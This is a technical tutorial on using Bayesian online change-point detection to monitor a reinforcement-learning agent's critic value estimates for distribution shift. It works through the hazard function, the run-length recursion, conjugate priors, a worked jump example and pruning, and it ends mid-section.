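# Bayesian online change-point detection on a reinforcement-learning agent's value estimates

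## Value estimates, distribution shift and change points

Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) estimates how long ago the process generating a series of numbers last changed, and updates that estimate as each number arrives. The numbers can come from a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. Many of these agents have a critic, a learned function that estimates future reward. If the critic's estimates change abruptly while the agent is operating, the agent's sensors or surroundings may no longer match those of its training, and an alarm could let an operator switch to a backup controller. Only a few studies have tried this or something close to it.

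### The agent and its critic

In one example task, a drone has to fly to a goal without hitting an obstacle. At each time step, the agent (the drone's control program) receives a state s, which consists of the drone's position and velocity and the positions of the goal and the obstacle. The agent chooses an action a using a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The drone then moves, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that scores the result under a scheme defined by the designers. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 when the drone reaches the goal and 0 at every other step.

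Training pushes the policy towards a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights on later rewards fall. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. The return reaches roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which for γ = 0.99 is 100 steps, or ten seconds for a drone that acts ten times a second.

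Many systems have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) gives the two usual forms of critic. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both depend on the policy as well as the state, so a drone that flies clumsily has lower true values at the same spot than one that flies well.

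A critic learns by comparing successive estimates. The temporal-difference error, in the form that *CA-AC-MPC* (2026) uses, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and training moves V(s_t) a small fraction of δ_t in the direction of the error. Suppose the drone is 15 steps from its goal and the critic is accurate, so that V = 0.8601. One uneventful step later the drone is 14 steps away, V = 0.8687, and the error is zero apart from rounding. If a gust leaves it 16 steps away instead, V = 0.8515 and the error is 0.99 × 0.8515 − 0.8601, or −0.017. The value itself rose on the uneventful step, because the goal came nearer. A monitor that reads V has to allow for movement of that sort on every normal flight.

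A value estimate is an expected return, not a measure of confidence, although Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, describe the Q-values of their drone's critic as a "direct indicator of decision confidence". A low value can be accurate if the goal is distant, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives an example of high values that were wrong. A language model that planned a robot's tasks sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up a table. The Q-functions had not been trained on such skills and gave some of them erroneously high values, so the planner selected them. The remedy was to measure the variance among several Q-functions, which was about ten times larger on invalid inputs than on the training data. However, *BCPPO* (2026) points out that disagreement among critics can come from limited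 data or unstable training, neither of which proves that an action is unsafe.

### What can shift, and how fast

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an agent encounters in use and the data it trained on. Unlike an image classifier, an agent helps to produce the data it encounters through its actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for shift detectors, starts from this difference. For example, a drone with a small error in its position flies somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, which changes all its later inputs.

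The inputs may change while the world stays the same. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a sensory anomaly and give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which makes a long run of readings wrong in the same way. A false satellite position has the same effect. The dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, may also change, which Nasvytis and colleagues call a semantic anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of each for a vehicle. Nightfall changes what an agent trained by day observes, while a different coefficient of friction on the tyres changes how the vehicle moves. For the drone, a damaged rotor or a heavier load would change the dynamics.

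Neither term covers a change in the reward, such as when the operator starts to penalise noise over houses while the sensors and physics stay the same. The agent's own policy can also change. After an update, the drone may take another route, and the critic then receives states that were rare before, even though nothing is faulty. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one agent's change of policy can alter the observations and rewards of other agents, so the effect can spread through a fleet.

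Any of these changes can be abrupt or gradual. Mittag and colleagues built both versions of one fault for a simulated lunar lander. In the abrupt version, every movement of the lander is scaled up by a constant factor, up to 2.5, from onset. In the gradual version, the factor rises to that level over 200 steps, and the early part of the rise looks almost like normal flight. The distinction matters here because standard BOCPD models changes as abrupt.

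The kind of shift also affects how well any detector can do. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine faults and scored how well each separated faulty from clean steps, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best score was 0.999 on noisy sensors, 0.697 on delayed observations, and 0.636 on a fault that distorted movement only when the main engine fired. The agent controlling the lander was a Q-network, so value estimates were available, but none of the eight detectors used them.

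### Why monitor the critic

The main advantage of monitoring value estimates is that a critic reduces each observation to one number, and a single stream is the easiest input for a change-point detector. The lander's state has eight numbers, and a camera image may have millions. The value estimate also reflects the task, so it should change little when a fault doesn't affect reaching the goal and a lot when a fault puts the goal out of reach. This is not guaranteed, because the critic was not trained on faulty inputs.

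Work on a related problem suggests that small summaries can be enough to detect a shift. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces each episode to a mean and one score of similarity to the training data. It matched or beat heavier detectors on standard tests while using about 600 times less computation, and its accuracy was about five percentage points higher on average. However, *DEEDEE* summarises observations, and a critic discards information that a mean of the observations may keep.

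A second advantage is that the monitor needs little data. Panda and Guo argue that people who falsify satellite signals adapt to the mission and its defences, which makes it impractical to collect a representative set of labelled attacks beforehand. A monitor on the critic needs only value estimates from normal operation. It can also run without rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* directly tests the rewards for a decline after training ends, which works where someone can observe them. The drone in the simple scheme above receives no reward until it arrives, so its rewards cannot reveal a problem during the flight, and a reward based on distance to the goal is wrong whenever the measured position is wrong. The critic gives a value estimate at every step, although this is a prediction rather than an observed outcome. Monitoring the temporal-difference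 error instead of the value would require rewards, since r_t is part of the formula.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that any shift in dynamics, however small, changes the values to which a critic would converge by at least a proportional amount. The proof does not support this, because it bounds one step of the argument from above where the conclusion needs a bound from below. The claim also fails in simple cases. For example, if new dynamics send the drone to a different next state of equal value, every value stays the same.

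### Keeping the critic, frozen or learning

Many deployed systems have no critic to monitor, because a drone needs only the policy to fly and developers often give the critic information that only a simulator can supply. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), which studies a walking robot, the critic receives such privileged inputs and is used only in training. In *Learning to Recover* (2025), which studies robots that get up after a fall, the critic receives collision states that exist only in simulation. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) observe that such methods typically assume the critic has access to the full state of the environment. Monitoring values therefore requires either keeping the critic, running it at each step and supplying all its inputs, or training a second critic on what the drone can sense in flight. Panda and Guo avoid this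 problem because their actor and critic share one state vector.

How the value estimates respond to a change depends on whether the critic is still learning. A frozen critic is a fixed function, so its outputs change only when its inputs do. A false position can change them, as can a damaged rotor that sends the drone off course. If the operator halves the bonus for arrival but the states and actions stay the same, the frozen critic's estimates do not change. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) use similar vocabulary for a different problem in *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning*. They test, from stored data, whether the environment's optimal Q-function itself has changed.

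While a critic is still learning, its outputs change even when nothing outside it has. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a study of language-model training, tracked a critic whose average prediction started at −5.5 and reached the true average return within about 20 training steps. The spread of its predictions kept narrowing long after that. A detector that assumed a fixed normal mean and spread would be wrong about the mean for a while and about the spread for much longer. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes the same problem with the prediction error of a learned environment model, where a fixed threshold raised false alarms on changes caused by learning itself. Its solution is a baseline that follows slow drift, so that only a jump crosses the threshold, but this baseline will also absorb a harmful change that comes on slowly enough.

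### Origins

E. S. Page published sequential tests for a change in 1954 and 1955. His cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of deviations from a target and signals when the total becomes too large (course slides, *Statistical Process Control*, 2026). Bayesian work mostly segmented complete records until Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an exact online calculation of the run length, the number of steps since the last change point. Fearnhead and Liu (2007), in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems*, arrived at much the same recursion by tracking the time of the most recent change point. In reinforcement learning, *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applied BOCPD to an agent that learns an explicit model of its environment, and named agents without such a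 model as a natural next step. Hussein, Keshk and Hussein (2024), in *Non-stationarity Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Monitoring*, monitored V and Q and detected altered dynamics in three benchmark environments, but they used hypothesis tests on the changes in value instead of BOCPD. The earliest use of BOCPD on critic values found in a literature search is Panda and Guo's 2025 drone study.

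### Detection delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the number of steps between a real change and the first alarm after it. The false alarm rate is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The rate needs a unit, because a rate of one in a thousand per step gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over a mission of 500 steps, if the alarms are independent.

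A more sensitive threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms, so either figure alone can mislead. A monitor that raises an alarm at every step, for example, has almost no delay. Mittag and colleagues count a missed change as if the alarm had come at the last step of the episode. Their faults begin at step 166 of at most 500, so a missed fault can enter the average as a delay of 333 steps. The average alone therefore doesn't distinguish a slow detector from one that detects faults quickly on some flights and misses them on others. For gradual faults, they measure delay from the start of the ramp, when the lander still moves almost normally, so part of the measured delay is time when there was hardly anything to detect.

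## How the run-length calculation works

A monitor receives the values in a data stream but no direct record of when the stream changed. BOCPD therefore assigns a probability to every possible run length, which is the time since the last change point. Each new value shifts probability towards the run lengths under which that value was likely. Detection delay and false alarms both depend on how fast the probability shifts.

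### Runs and segments

The model behind the calculation divides the stream x₁, x₂, … into segments separated by change points. Adams and MacKay assume that values within a segment are independent and identically distributed, for example as draws from a normal distribution with a fixed mean. They also assume that each segment's parameters, such as that mean, are drawn independently from one prior distribution, so knowing the old mean does not help to predict the new one.

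If values within a segment are independent and identically distributed, their order doesn't matter, so a program can replace the segment with a count and one or two totals. Successive value estimates from a critic usually depend on each other, so raw values violate this assumption. The model also assumes that each segment's parameters are independent of those in other segments, which makes data from before a change point irrelevant after it. If a drone's position error goes away and its value estimates return to their old level, the model treats the recovery as a third segment, unrelated to the first.

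The run length r_t is the number of values in the current segment, up to and including x_t. If r_t = 20, the last 20 values belong to the current segment. If r_t = 0, a segment has just ended with x_t, and the new one is empty until the next value arrives. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero.

### The hazard function

How often changes occur is a separate part of the model. Let P_gap(g) be the probability that a segment contains exactly g values. The hazard function H(τ) is the probability that a segment ends at its τ-th value, given that it has lasted that long:

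$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)}{\sum_{g=\tau}^{\infty} P_{\text{gap}}(g)}$$

For example, if all segment lengths from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the hazard is 1/10 at the first value, 1/5 at the sixth and 1 at the tenth.

Most applications use a constant hazard. Suppose that a change follows each value with probability 1/λ, whatever happened before. A segment of g values then requires g − 1 steps without a change and one step with a change, so

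$$P_{\text{gap}}(g) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{g-1} \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is λ. A segment lasts to its τ-th value if the first τ − 1 steps bring no change, which has probability (1 − 1/λ)^(τ−1). That is also the sum in the denominator of the hazard function, so

$$H(\tau) = \frac{(1 - 1/\lambda)^{\tau-1}\,(1/\lambda)}{(1 - 1/\lambda)^{\tau-1}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

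The hazard no longer depends on τ, so a segment that has lasted 1,000 steps is exactly as likely to end at the next step as one that has lasted 10. This assumption is a poor fit for a part that wears out, such as a rotor bearing, but it is reasonable when nobody knows what will cause the change. *BLAST* (2025), which applies BOCPD to images, recommends a constant hazard in that situation and a hazard function built from knowledge of the system when that knowledge is available.

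A constant hazard also fixes the expected number of changes under the prior. As Fearnhead and Liu note, the number of change points in a record of given length then has a binomial distribution. With λ = 100, the expected number in a 500-step flight is five, which is far too many for most drones. In *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points*, Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) show that under a constant hazard, the predicted time until the next change does not depend on the data. BOCPD can then estimate when the last change happened but gives no warning of the next one.

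### The recursion

Write x_{1:t} for the first t values. The aim is the posterior P(r_t | x_{1:t}), the probability of each run length given the data. Adams and MacKay calculate it through the joint probability of run length and data, because each joint probability follows from those of the previous step. Summing over the previous run length and applying the product rule gives

$$P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;P(r_t \mid r_{t-1} = r)$$

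Here π_t(r) is the predictive distribution for a run of length r, evaluated at the new value x_t. Because segments have independent parameters, it depends on earlier data only through the r values just before x_t. The factor before it is the previous step's result, and the factor after it comes from the hazard function. The hazard doesn't depend on the data because, in the model, segment lengths are independent of the values.

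A run of length r + 1 can only have grown from a run of length r. The sum then has a single term, which gives the growth step:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;[1 - H(r+1)]$$

A run of length 0 can follow a run of any length, so the change step keeps the whole sum:

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;H(r+1)$$

Dividing the joint probability of a run length k by the total over all run lengths j gives its posterior probability:

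$$P(r_t = k \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(r_t = k,\, x_{1:t})}{\sum_{j \ge 0} P(r_t = j,\, x_{1:t})}$$

Finally, the program updates the statistics of each run. For the run of length r + 1, it copies the count and totals from the run of length r and updates them to include x_t. It starts the run of length 0 from the prior.

The hazard function takes r + 1 as its argument because a run of r values and the new value x_t together make a segment of r + 1 values. Adams and MacKay use r + 1 in their equation but r in their printed algorithm. The two versions are equivalent only if the hazard is constant.

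When the hazard is constant, every term in the change step contains the same factor 1/λ, so after normalisation the probability of run length 0 is always exactly 1/λ. This makes sense because, as Grant (2014) explains in *Bayesian Changepoint Detection in Solar Activity Data*, a change that occurs right after x_t cannot show up until the next value arrives. Evidence of a change therefore appears at run length 1 or more, and an alarm that waits for the probability of run length 0 to rise will never go off.

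Fearnhead and Liu avoid this by applying the hazard before they score the new value, so a segment that begins with x_t already includes x_t. The arithmetic is the same and only when one reads the probabilities differs, but anyone comparing two programs needs to know which order each uses.

If the program normalises at every step, the total in the denominator is the density of the new value given all earlier ones, averaged over the possible run lengths. This density serves as a forecast, which Gundersen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection*, liken to an exponentially weighted moving average that learns its weights from the data. The forecast draws on many past values when a long run is probable, and on only a few after a jump.

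Normalising at every step is also necessary in practice. The joint probability is a product of one density per value, so it shrinks quickly. For normal values with variance 1, the average factor is about 0.24, and the product rounds to zero in double precision after a little over 500 steps. Grant ran into this problem. Using the previous step's posterior instead of the joint probability in the growth and change steps avoids it. The two differ by a constant factor that cancels in the division.

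### Starting conditions

The recursion needs a distribution for r₀, the run length before the first value. If a segment begins when the monitoring does, all the probability goes on r₀ = 0. If the process was already under way, Adams and MacKay make the probability of r₀ = τ proportional to the probability that a segment lasts longer than τ values. For geometric gaps this gives

$$P(r_0 = \tau) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{\tau}$$

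Starting from r₀ = 0 is simpler, and most programs do it. However, the first run then begins with the same vague prior as every later one, even when the designer has hours of nominal data. The monitor's predictions are so broad during the first few steps that a jump hardly stands out. The designer can avoid this by starting with a run that already contains some nominal values, as in the worked example below.

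### Normal values with known noise variance

The recursion does not specify the distribution of values within a segment. Calculation is fast if the prior is conjugate, meaning the posterior after each value has the same form as the prior and only its parameters change. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the updates for normally distributed data.

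In the simplest case, the values in a segment are normal with an unknown mean μ and a known noise variance σ². The prior on μ is normal with mean m₀ and variance v₀. After r values, the posterior on μ is normal with mean m_r and variance v_r, and one more value x changes these to

$$\frac{1}{v_{r+1}} = \frac{1}{v_r} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m_{r+1} = v_{r+1}\left(\frac{m_r}{v_r} + \frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

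The reciprocal of a variance is a precision, and precisions add. Each value contributes 1/σ², and the new mean is an average of the old mean and the new value, weighted by their precisions. After r values in total, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{v_r} = \frac{1}{v_0} + \frac{r}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m_r = v_r\left(\frac{m_0}{v_0} + \frac{\text{sum of the } r \text{ values}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The predictive distribution for the next value is

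$$x_t \mid r_{t-1} = r \;\sim\; N(m_r,\; v_r + \sigma^2)$$

The predictive variance is the sum of the noise variance of a single value, σ², and the remaining uncertainty about the segment's mean, v_r. For a long run, v_r is close to zero, so most of the variance comes from noise. For a run of length 0, the predictive variance is v₀ + σ².

In pseudocode, the full monitor for this case is:

```
p = [1]                 # p[r]: probability of run length r
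m = [m0];  v = [v0]     # posterior mean and variance of mu for each run

for each new value x:
    for every r in the list:
        w[r] = p[r] * normal_density(x, mean=m[r], variance=v[r]+s2)

    new_p[0] = sum over r of w[r] * H(r+1)            # change
    new_m[0] = m0;  new_v[0] = v0

    for every r in the list:
        new_p[r+1] = w[r] * (1 - H(r+1))              # growth
        new_v[r+1] = 1 / (1/v[r] + 1/s2)
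        new_m[r+1] = new_v[r+1] * (m[r]/v[r] + x/s2)

    p = new_p / sum(new_p)                            # normalise
    m = new_m;  v = new_v
```

Here s2 is the noise variance. The formulas above use a variance, but the density functions in many libraries, including SciPy, take a standard deviation, so it is easy to pass the wrong value.

### A jump worked by hand

Suppose the noise variance is 1, the hazard is 0.01, and the prior on a new segment's mean has mean 0 and variance 9. The first 20 values average 0. Run length 20 has probability 0.99, and run length 0 has probability 0.01. In a real stream, each run length in between would also have a probability of a few thousandths. Two values of 4 then arrive.

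For the run of 20, the precision of the mean is 1/9 + 20 = 20.11, so v₂₀ = 0.050 and the predictive distribution is N(0, 1.050). The density at 4 is 0.000191. For run length 0, the predictive distribution is N(0, 10), and the density at 4 is 0.0567. The value 4 is therefore about 300 times more likely under a new segment than under the old one.

Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.000191 = 0.000189 for the old run and 0.01 × 0.0567 = 0.000567 for the new one. The new run's share of the total, 0.000756, is 0.750. The growth step multiplies this share by 0.99, so the probability that the current run began with the jump is 0.743.

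Before the second 4, the run that began with the jump has one value in it. Its precision is 1/9 + 1 = 1.11, so v₁ = 0.9 and m₁ = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which makes the predictive distribution N(3.6, 1.9). The old run also includes the first 4, but its mean has moved only to 0.19. The second 4 has a density of 0.277 under the new run and 0.000381 under the old run. The table gives both steps.

| Value | Run length before | Probability before | Predictive distribution | Density at 4 | Run length after | Probability after |
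|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 20 | 0.990 | N(0, 1.050) | 0.000191 | 21 | 0.247 |
| | 0 | 0.010 | N(0, 10) | 0.0567 | 1 | 0.743 |
| | any | | | | 0 | 0.010 |
| Second 4 | 21 | 0.247 | N(0.19, 1.047) | 0.000381 | 22 | 0.0005 |
| | 1 | 0.743 | N(3.6, 1.9) | 0.277 | 2 | 0.987 |
| | 0 | 0.010 | N(0, 10) | 0.0567 | 1 | 0.003 |
| | any | | | | 0 | 0.010 |

The most probable run length drops from 20 to 1, then rises to 2. After the second value, the run that began with the jump has probability 0.987, close to its maximum of 0.99, because run length 0 always has probability 0.01.

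With these settings, a single value must lie at least 3.7 noise standard deviations from the old mean for the new run to overtake the old one. After a smaller jump, the new run needs several values to overtake it. If the first value had been an isolated outlier, with the second value at 0 instead of 4, the probability of the run that began with the outlier would have fallen from 0.743 to 0.07, and the old run's probability would have recovered to 0.91. The alarm rule determines whether the monitor would already have raised an alarm by then.

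### Why the prior for a new segment must be wide

Fitting the prior on a new segment's mean to nominal data can give a jump too little probability when it first appears. Suppose that, over many normal flights, the mean of the signal varies with a variance of only 0.01, and the designer uses that as the prior variance. The first value of a new segment then has the predictive distribution N(0, 1.01), whose density at 4 is 0.000144, slightly less than the 0.000191 under the old run. After the first 4, the run that began with the jump has a probability of 0.0075, compared with 0.743 under the wide prior.

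That calculation leaves the old run unchanged. In an actual program, the old run would also have started from the narrow prior, which makes the probability 0.010. Either way, the jump provides no evidence of a change, because both runs predict values near 0 and a value of 4 is equally unlikely under each. BOCPD responds only to differences between the runs' predictions.

With a narrow prior, a new run's estimate moves slowly toward the new level, even as more data arrives. In the known-variance model, a prior variance of 0.01 has the same weight as 100 earlier observations at the prior mean, so after one value of 4 the new run's estimated mean is 0.04. The wide prior has the weight of one ninth of an observation, which gives an estimate of 3.6. If the stream stays at 4 and both runs started from the narrow prior, the run that began with the jump needs 23 values to overtake the old run, compared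 with one value under the wide prior.

The prior on a new segment has to describe the values that could follow a change. Nominal data shows only the values when nothing is wrong, so the range of possible returns is a better starting point for setting the prior's width for a critic. If the drone receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, true values lie between 0 and 1, and a prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 covers most of that range. The noise variance can still be estimated from nominal data.

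A prior can also be too wide. Spreading the probability over a larger range lowers the density at every point in the middle, including the one where the new values fall. In the worked example, these are the probabilities of the run that began with the jump after a single value of 4:

| Prior variance of the new segment's mean | Probability after the first 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.74 |
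| 15 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |

The best prior variance for a jump of 4 is 15, which makes the predictive variance 16, the square of the jump. The penalty is small for a moderately larger variance and severe for a much smaller one, so a wider prior is the safer choice when the designer is unsure. But as the prior variance goes to infinity, the density under a new segment goes to zero and the monitor stops detecting anything. A flat prior, which is harmless in many other Bayesian calculations, therefore does not work here. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) states that its own detector also needs a proper prior on the change, and that the prior's shape determines which sizes of change the detector finds easily.

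Yang and colleagues also describe putting a prior on the size of the change, instead of drawing each segment's mean from one fixed prior. This prior is centred on zero, so the new mean is most likely to be near the old one. The approach suits a signal whose normal level differs from flight to flight, because the designer only has to specify how large a jump is plausible. However, the segments' parameters are no longer independent, so the standard recursion doesn't apply. Their method avoids this problem by allowing at most one change, which is enough if an operator takes over after the first alarm.

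### Unknown noise variance

The noise variance may be unknown, or a fault may change it. A critic's estimates could become erratic while their average stays the same. In that case σ² gets a prior as well. The conjugate choice is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(a, b), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim N\!\left(m,\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa}\right)$$

The number κ is the weight of the prior on the mean, counted in observations. A small κ therefore gives a wide prior. The parameters a and b describe the noise variance, whose prior mean is b/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1. A new value x changes the four parameters of a run as follows:

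$$b \leftarrow b + \frac{\kappa\,(x - m)^2}{2(\kappa + 1)}, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad m \leftarrow \frac{\kappa m + x}{\kappa + 1}, \qquad \kappa \leftarrow \kappa + 1$$

The update of b uses the old values of m and κ, so b has to be updated before them. Murphy derives the same formulas from an equivalent form of the model, which puts a gamma prior on the precision 1/σ².

Averaging over both unknowns turns the predictive distribution into a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom, centred on m, with

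$$\text{squared scale} = \frac{b\,(\kappa + 1)}{a\,\kappa}$$

The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, especially when 2a is small. It therefore gives large deviations more probability when a run contains few values, and it approaches a normal distribution as values accumulate. The pseudocode changes only in that the Student-t density replaces the normal density and each run stores four numbers instead of two.

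In the worked example, detection is somewhat slower when the noise variance is unknown. With κ = 1/9, a = 5 and b = 4, the expected noise variance is 1 and the prior on the mean is about as wide as before. If the 20 earlier values have mean 0 and variance 1, the old run has a = 15 and b = 14. The density of the first value after the jump, 4, is then 0.00047 under the old run, about two and a half times what it was with known variance. The run that began with the jump has probability 0.51 after its first value and 0.97 after its second, compared with 0.74 and 0.99 when the variance was known.

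The delay arises because a large value can now mean that the noise is larger than it seemed, rather than that the old run has ended. Once the old run includes the first 4, its expected noise variance rises from 1.0 to 1.5. A designer who can measure the noise variance well on nominal data, and who cares mainly about shifts in level, will detect them sooner by treating the variance as known. But any error in the assumed variance then goes uncorrected, so if the real noise is twice as large as assumed, ordinary fluctuations will look like jumps.

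Badly chosen priors can also produce far too many detections. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found this with firewall traffic in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*. Their default settings were κ = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.01 and m = 0, which centred the predicted values for a new segment at 0 with a scale of about 0.45, although the data were byte counts. On a series of 21,600 one-minute totals, the detector reported 1,280 change points. When they set m and b from the mean and variance of the first few values, it reported 86. The series had no labels, so it is unknown how many of the 86 were real, but the default settings gave a change every 17 minutes on average, which is hardly plausible.

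Their tuning rule sets the squared scale for a new segment equal to the variance of the early data. The method can still detect jumps if a stays at its default of 0.1, because the Student-t distribution then has only 0.2 degrees of freedom. Its tails are so heavy that a value several standard deviations away is still far more likely under a new segment than under a long run. The same rule would be a mistake with a larger a or a normal predictive distribution because, by the argument above, a new segment no wider than the ordinary data should make jumps almost undetectable.

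### The well-log demonstration, cost and pruning

Adams and MacKay first tried the algorithm on 4,050 measurements of nuclear magnetic response taken while drilling a well, a standard geological dataset. The response stays roughly level within a layer of rock and jumps at the boundary to the next layer. They used the normal model with a changing mean, a prior with mean 115,000 and standard deviation 10,000, and λ = 250. In the 1,100 measurements they plotted, the run length dropped towards zero where the mean visibly jumped, and the predictive variance rose after each jump because the new run had little data. They judged the match by eye and gave no figures for detection delays or false alarms, so the example mainly illustrates the method.

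At step t there are t possible run lengths, and each needs one evaluation of the predictive density, so the work per step grows in proportion to t and the total work in proportion to its square. For the record's 4,050 measurements, Grant counted more than eight million evaluations. A flight of 500 steps needs about 125,000, which even a small onboard computer can handle easily. The recursion also needs little memory because it uses only the most recent set of probabilities. A program needs the full history only to draw the posterior over time or reconstruct earlier change points.

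A monitor that runs for days has to limit the number of run lengths it tracks. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. After a clear change, this removes the old runs quickly, and the average computation per step is then on the order of the expected run length. However, a monitor on a critic will spend most of its time in normal periods. During a long normal period, almost all the probability is on the longest run, so there is no tail to cut and the list keeps growing.

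Wang and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the number of run lengths their program keeps. When a new one would exceed the limit, the program deletes the least probable. They found that results remained stable with as few as 10 run lengths. Any scheme of this kind risks deleting new runs. A run starts with probability 1/λ and becomes less probable with each value that fits the old run, so the run that began at the true start of a small or gradual shift can be among the first deleted. Another new run starts at the next step, so the monitor can still detect the shift, but later and with the wrong starting time. For the same reason, a program that deletes every run length below a fixed probability needs a threshold well below 1/λ.

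Fearnhead and Liu use random selection to limit the error from discarding candidates. They keep every candidate whose probability is above a cutoff α and draw some of the others at random, giving each one drawn the probability α. This leaves each candidate's probability unchanged on average, so weak candidates are not systematically lost. One round of selection introduces an error of at most α into the cumulative distribution.

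Yang and colleagues' program merges neighbouring change times into intervals instead of deleting any, giving priority to those that have little probability and lead to similar estimates of the parameters after the change. Two candidate start times one step apart, 300 steps ago, make nearly the same predictions, so little is lost by treating them as one. In their simulations, with constant computation per step, merging gave a more accurate distribution for the time of the change than pruning did. That accuracy matters to an operator who wants to know which part of a flight to distrust, but a short list of run lengths is probably enough for an alarm alone.

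## Choosing and preparing the value signal

BOCPD assumes that its input varies independently around a fixed mean, but a critic's raw output does not, even on an ordinary flight. The designer therefore has to derive a signal from the critic that looks roughly like steady noise when nothing is wrong and changes when something is.

### Trend and correlation in raw values

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, an accurate critic gives a value of 0.37 at 100 steps from the goal, 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.90 at 10 steps. The value rises during a normal flight only because the drone gets closer to the goal, but a model in which each segment has a constant mean can only fit this rise as a series of level segments. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the hazard is 0.01, and the prior on a new segment's mean is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of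 0.3. At about 50 steps from the goal, the value rises by 0.006 per step, and after roughly 15 steps two level segments are more probable than one. The most probable run length then drops, even though the flight is normal. By contrast, a drone that hovers in place because of a fault produces a constant value, which fits the model well.

Drift of this kind can also make a detector look better than it is. Mittag and colleagues scored clean flights of their simulated lander as if a fault had begun at step 166. A detector whose scores don't drift would get 0.5 on this test. One that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge got 0.812, and five others got between 0.64 and 0.68. When they compared faulty steps with clean steps at the same time in the flight, the divergence detector's average over the nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so most of its apparent success came from normal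 drift.

Panda and Guo monitor raw Q-values and estimate a single mean and variance from nominal flights, although the Q-values climb towards zero during those flights. The pooled variance therefore includes this trend as if it were noise. In the simple reward scheme, the climb alone gives the pooled values of a 100-step flight a standard deviation of 0.18. A false position that puts the drone 80 steps from the goal instead of 50 lowers the value by 0.16, which is less than one standard deviation.

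The correlation between values comes from the Bellman equation, which an exact critic satisfies:

$$V(s_t) = E\left[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\,\right]$$

Successive values are correlated because each one is the expected reward plus the discounted next value. A drone that is ahead of schedule now, for example, will probably still be ahead at the next step. The simplest model of this correlation is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus independent noise. With ρ = 0.9, the average of a long run has 19 times the variance it would have if the values were independent. BOCPD that assumes independent values can therefore flag a slow, harmless fluctuation as a new segment. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports the same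 weakness in a non-Bayesian detector, which could raise alarms constantly on AR(1) noise unless adjusted.

Q(s,a) has the same trend and correlation as V(s), but it also takes the action as an input. If an actuator sticks, the drone carries out a different action from the one the policy commands. A monitor that passes the executed action to the critic may detect the fault at once. If it passes the commanded action instead, it can't detect the fault until the drone reaches unusual states.

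### The step-to-step change in value

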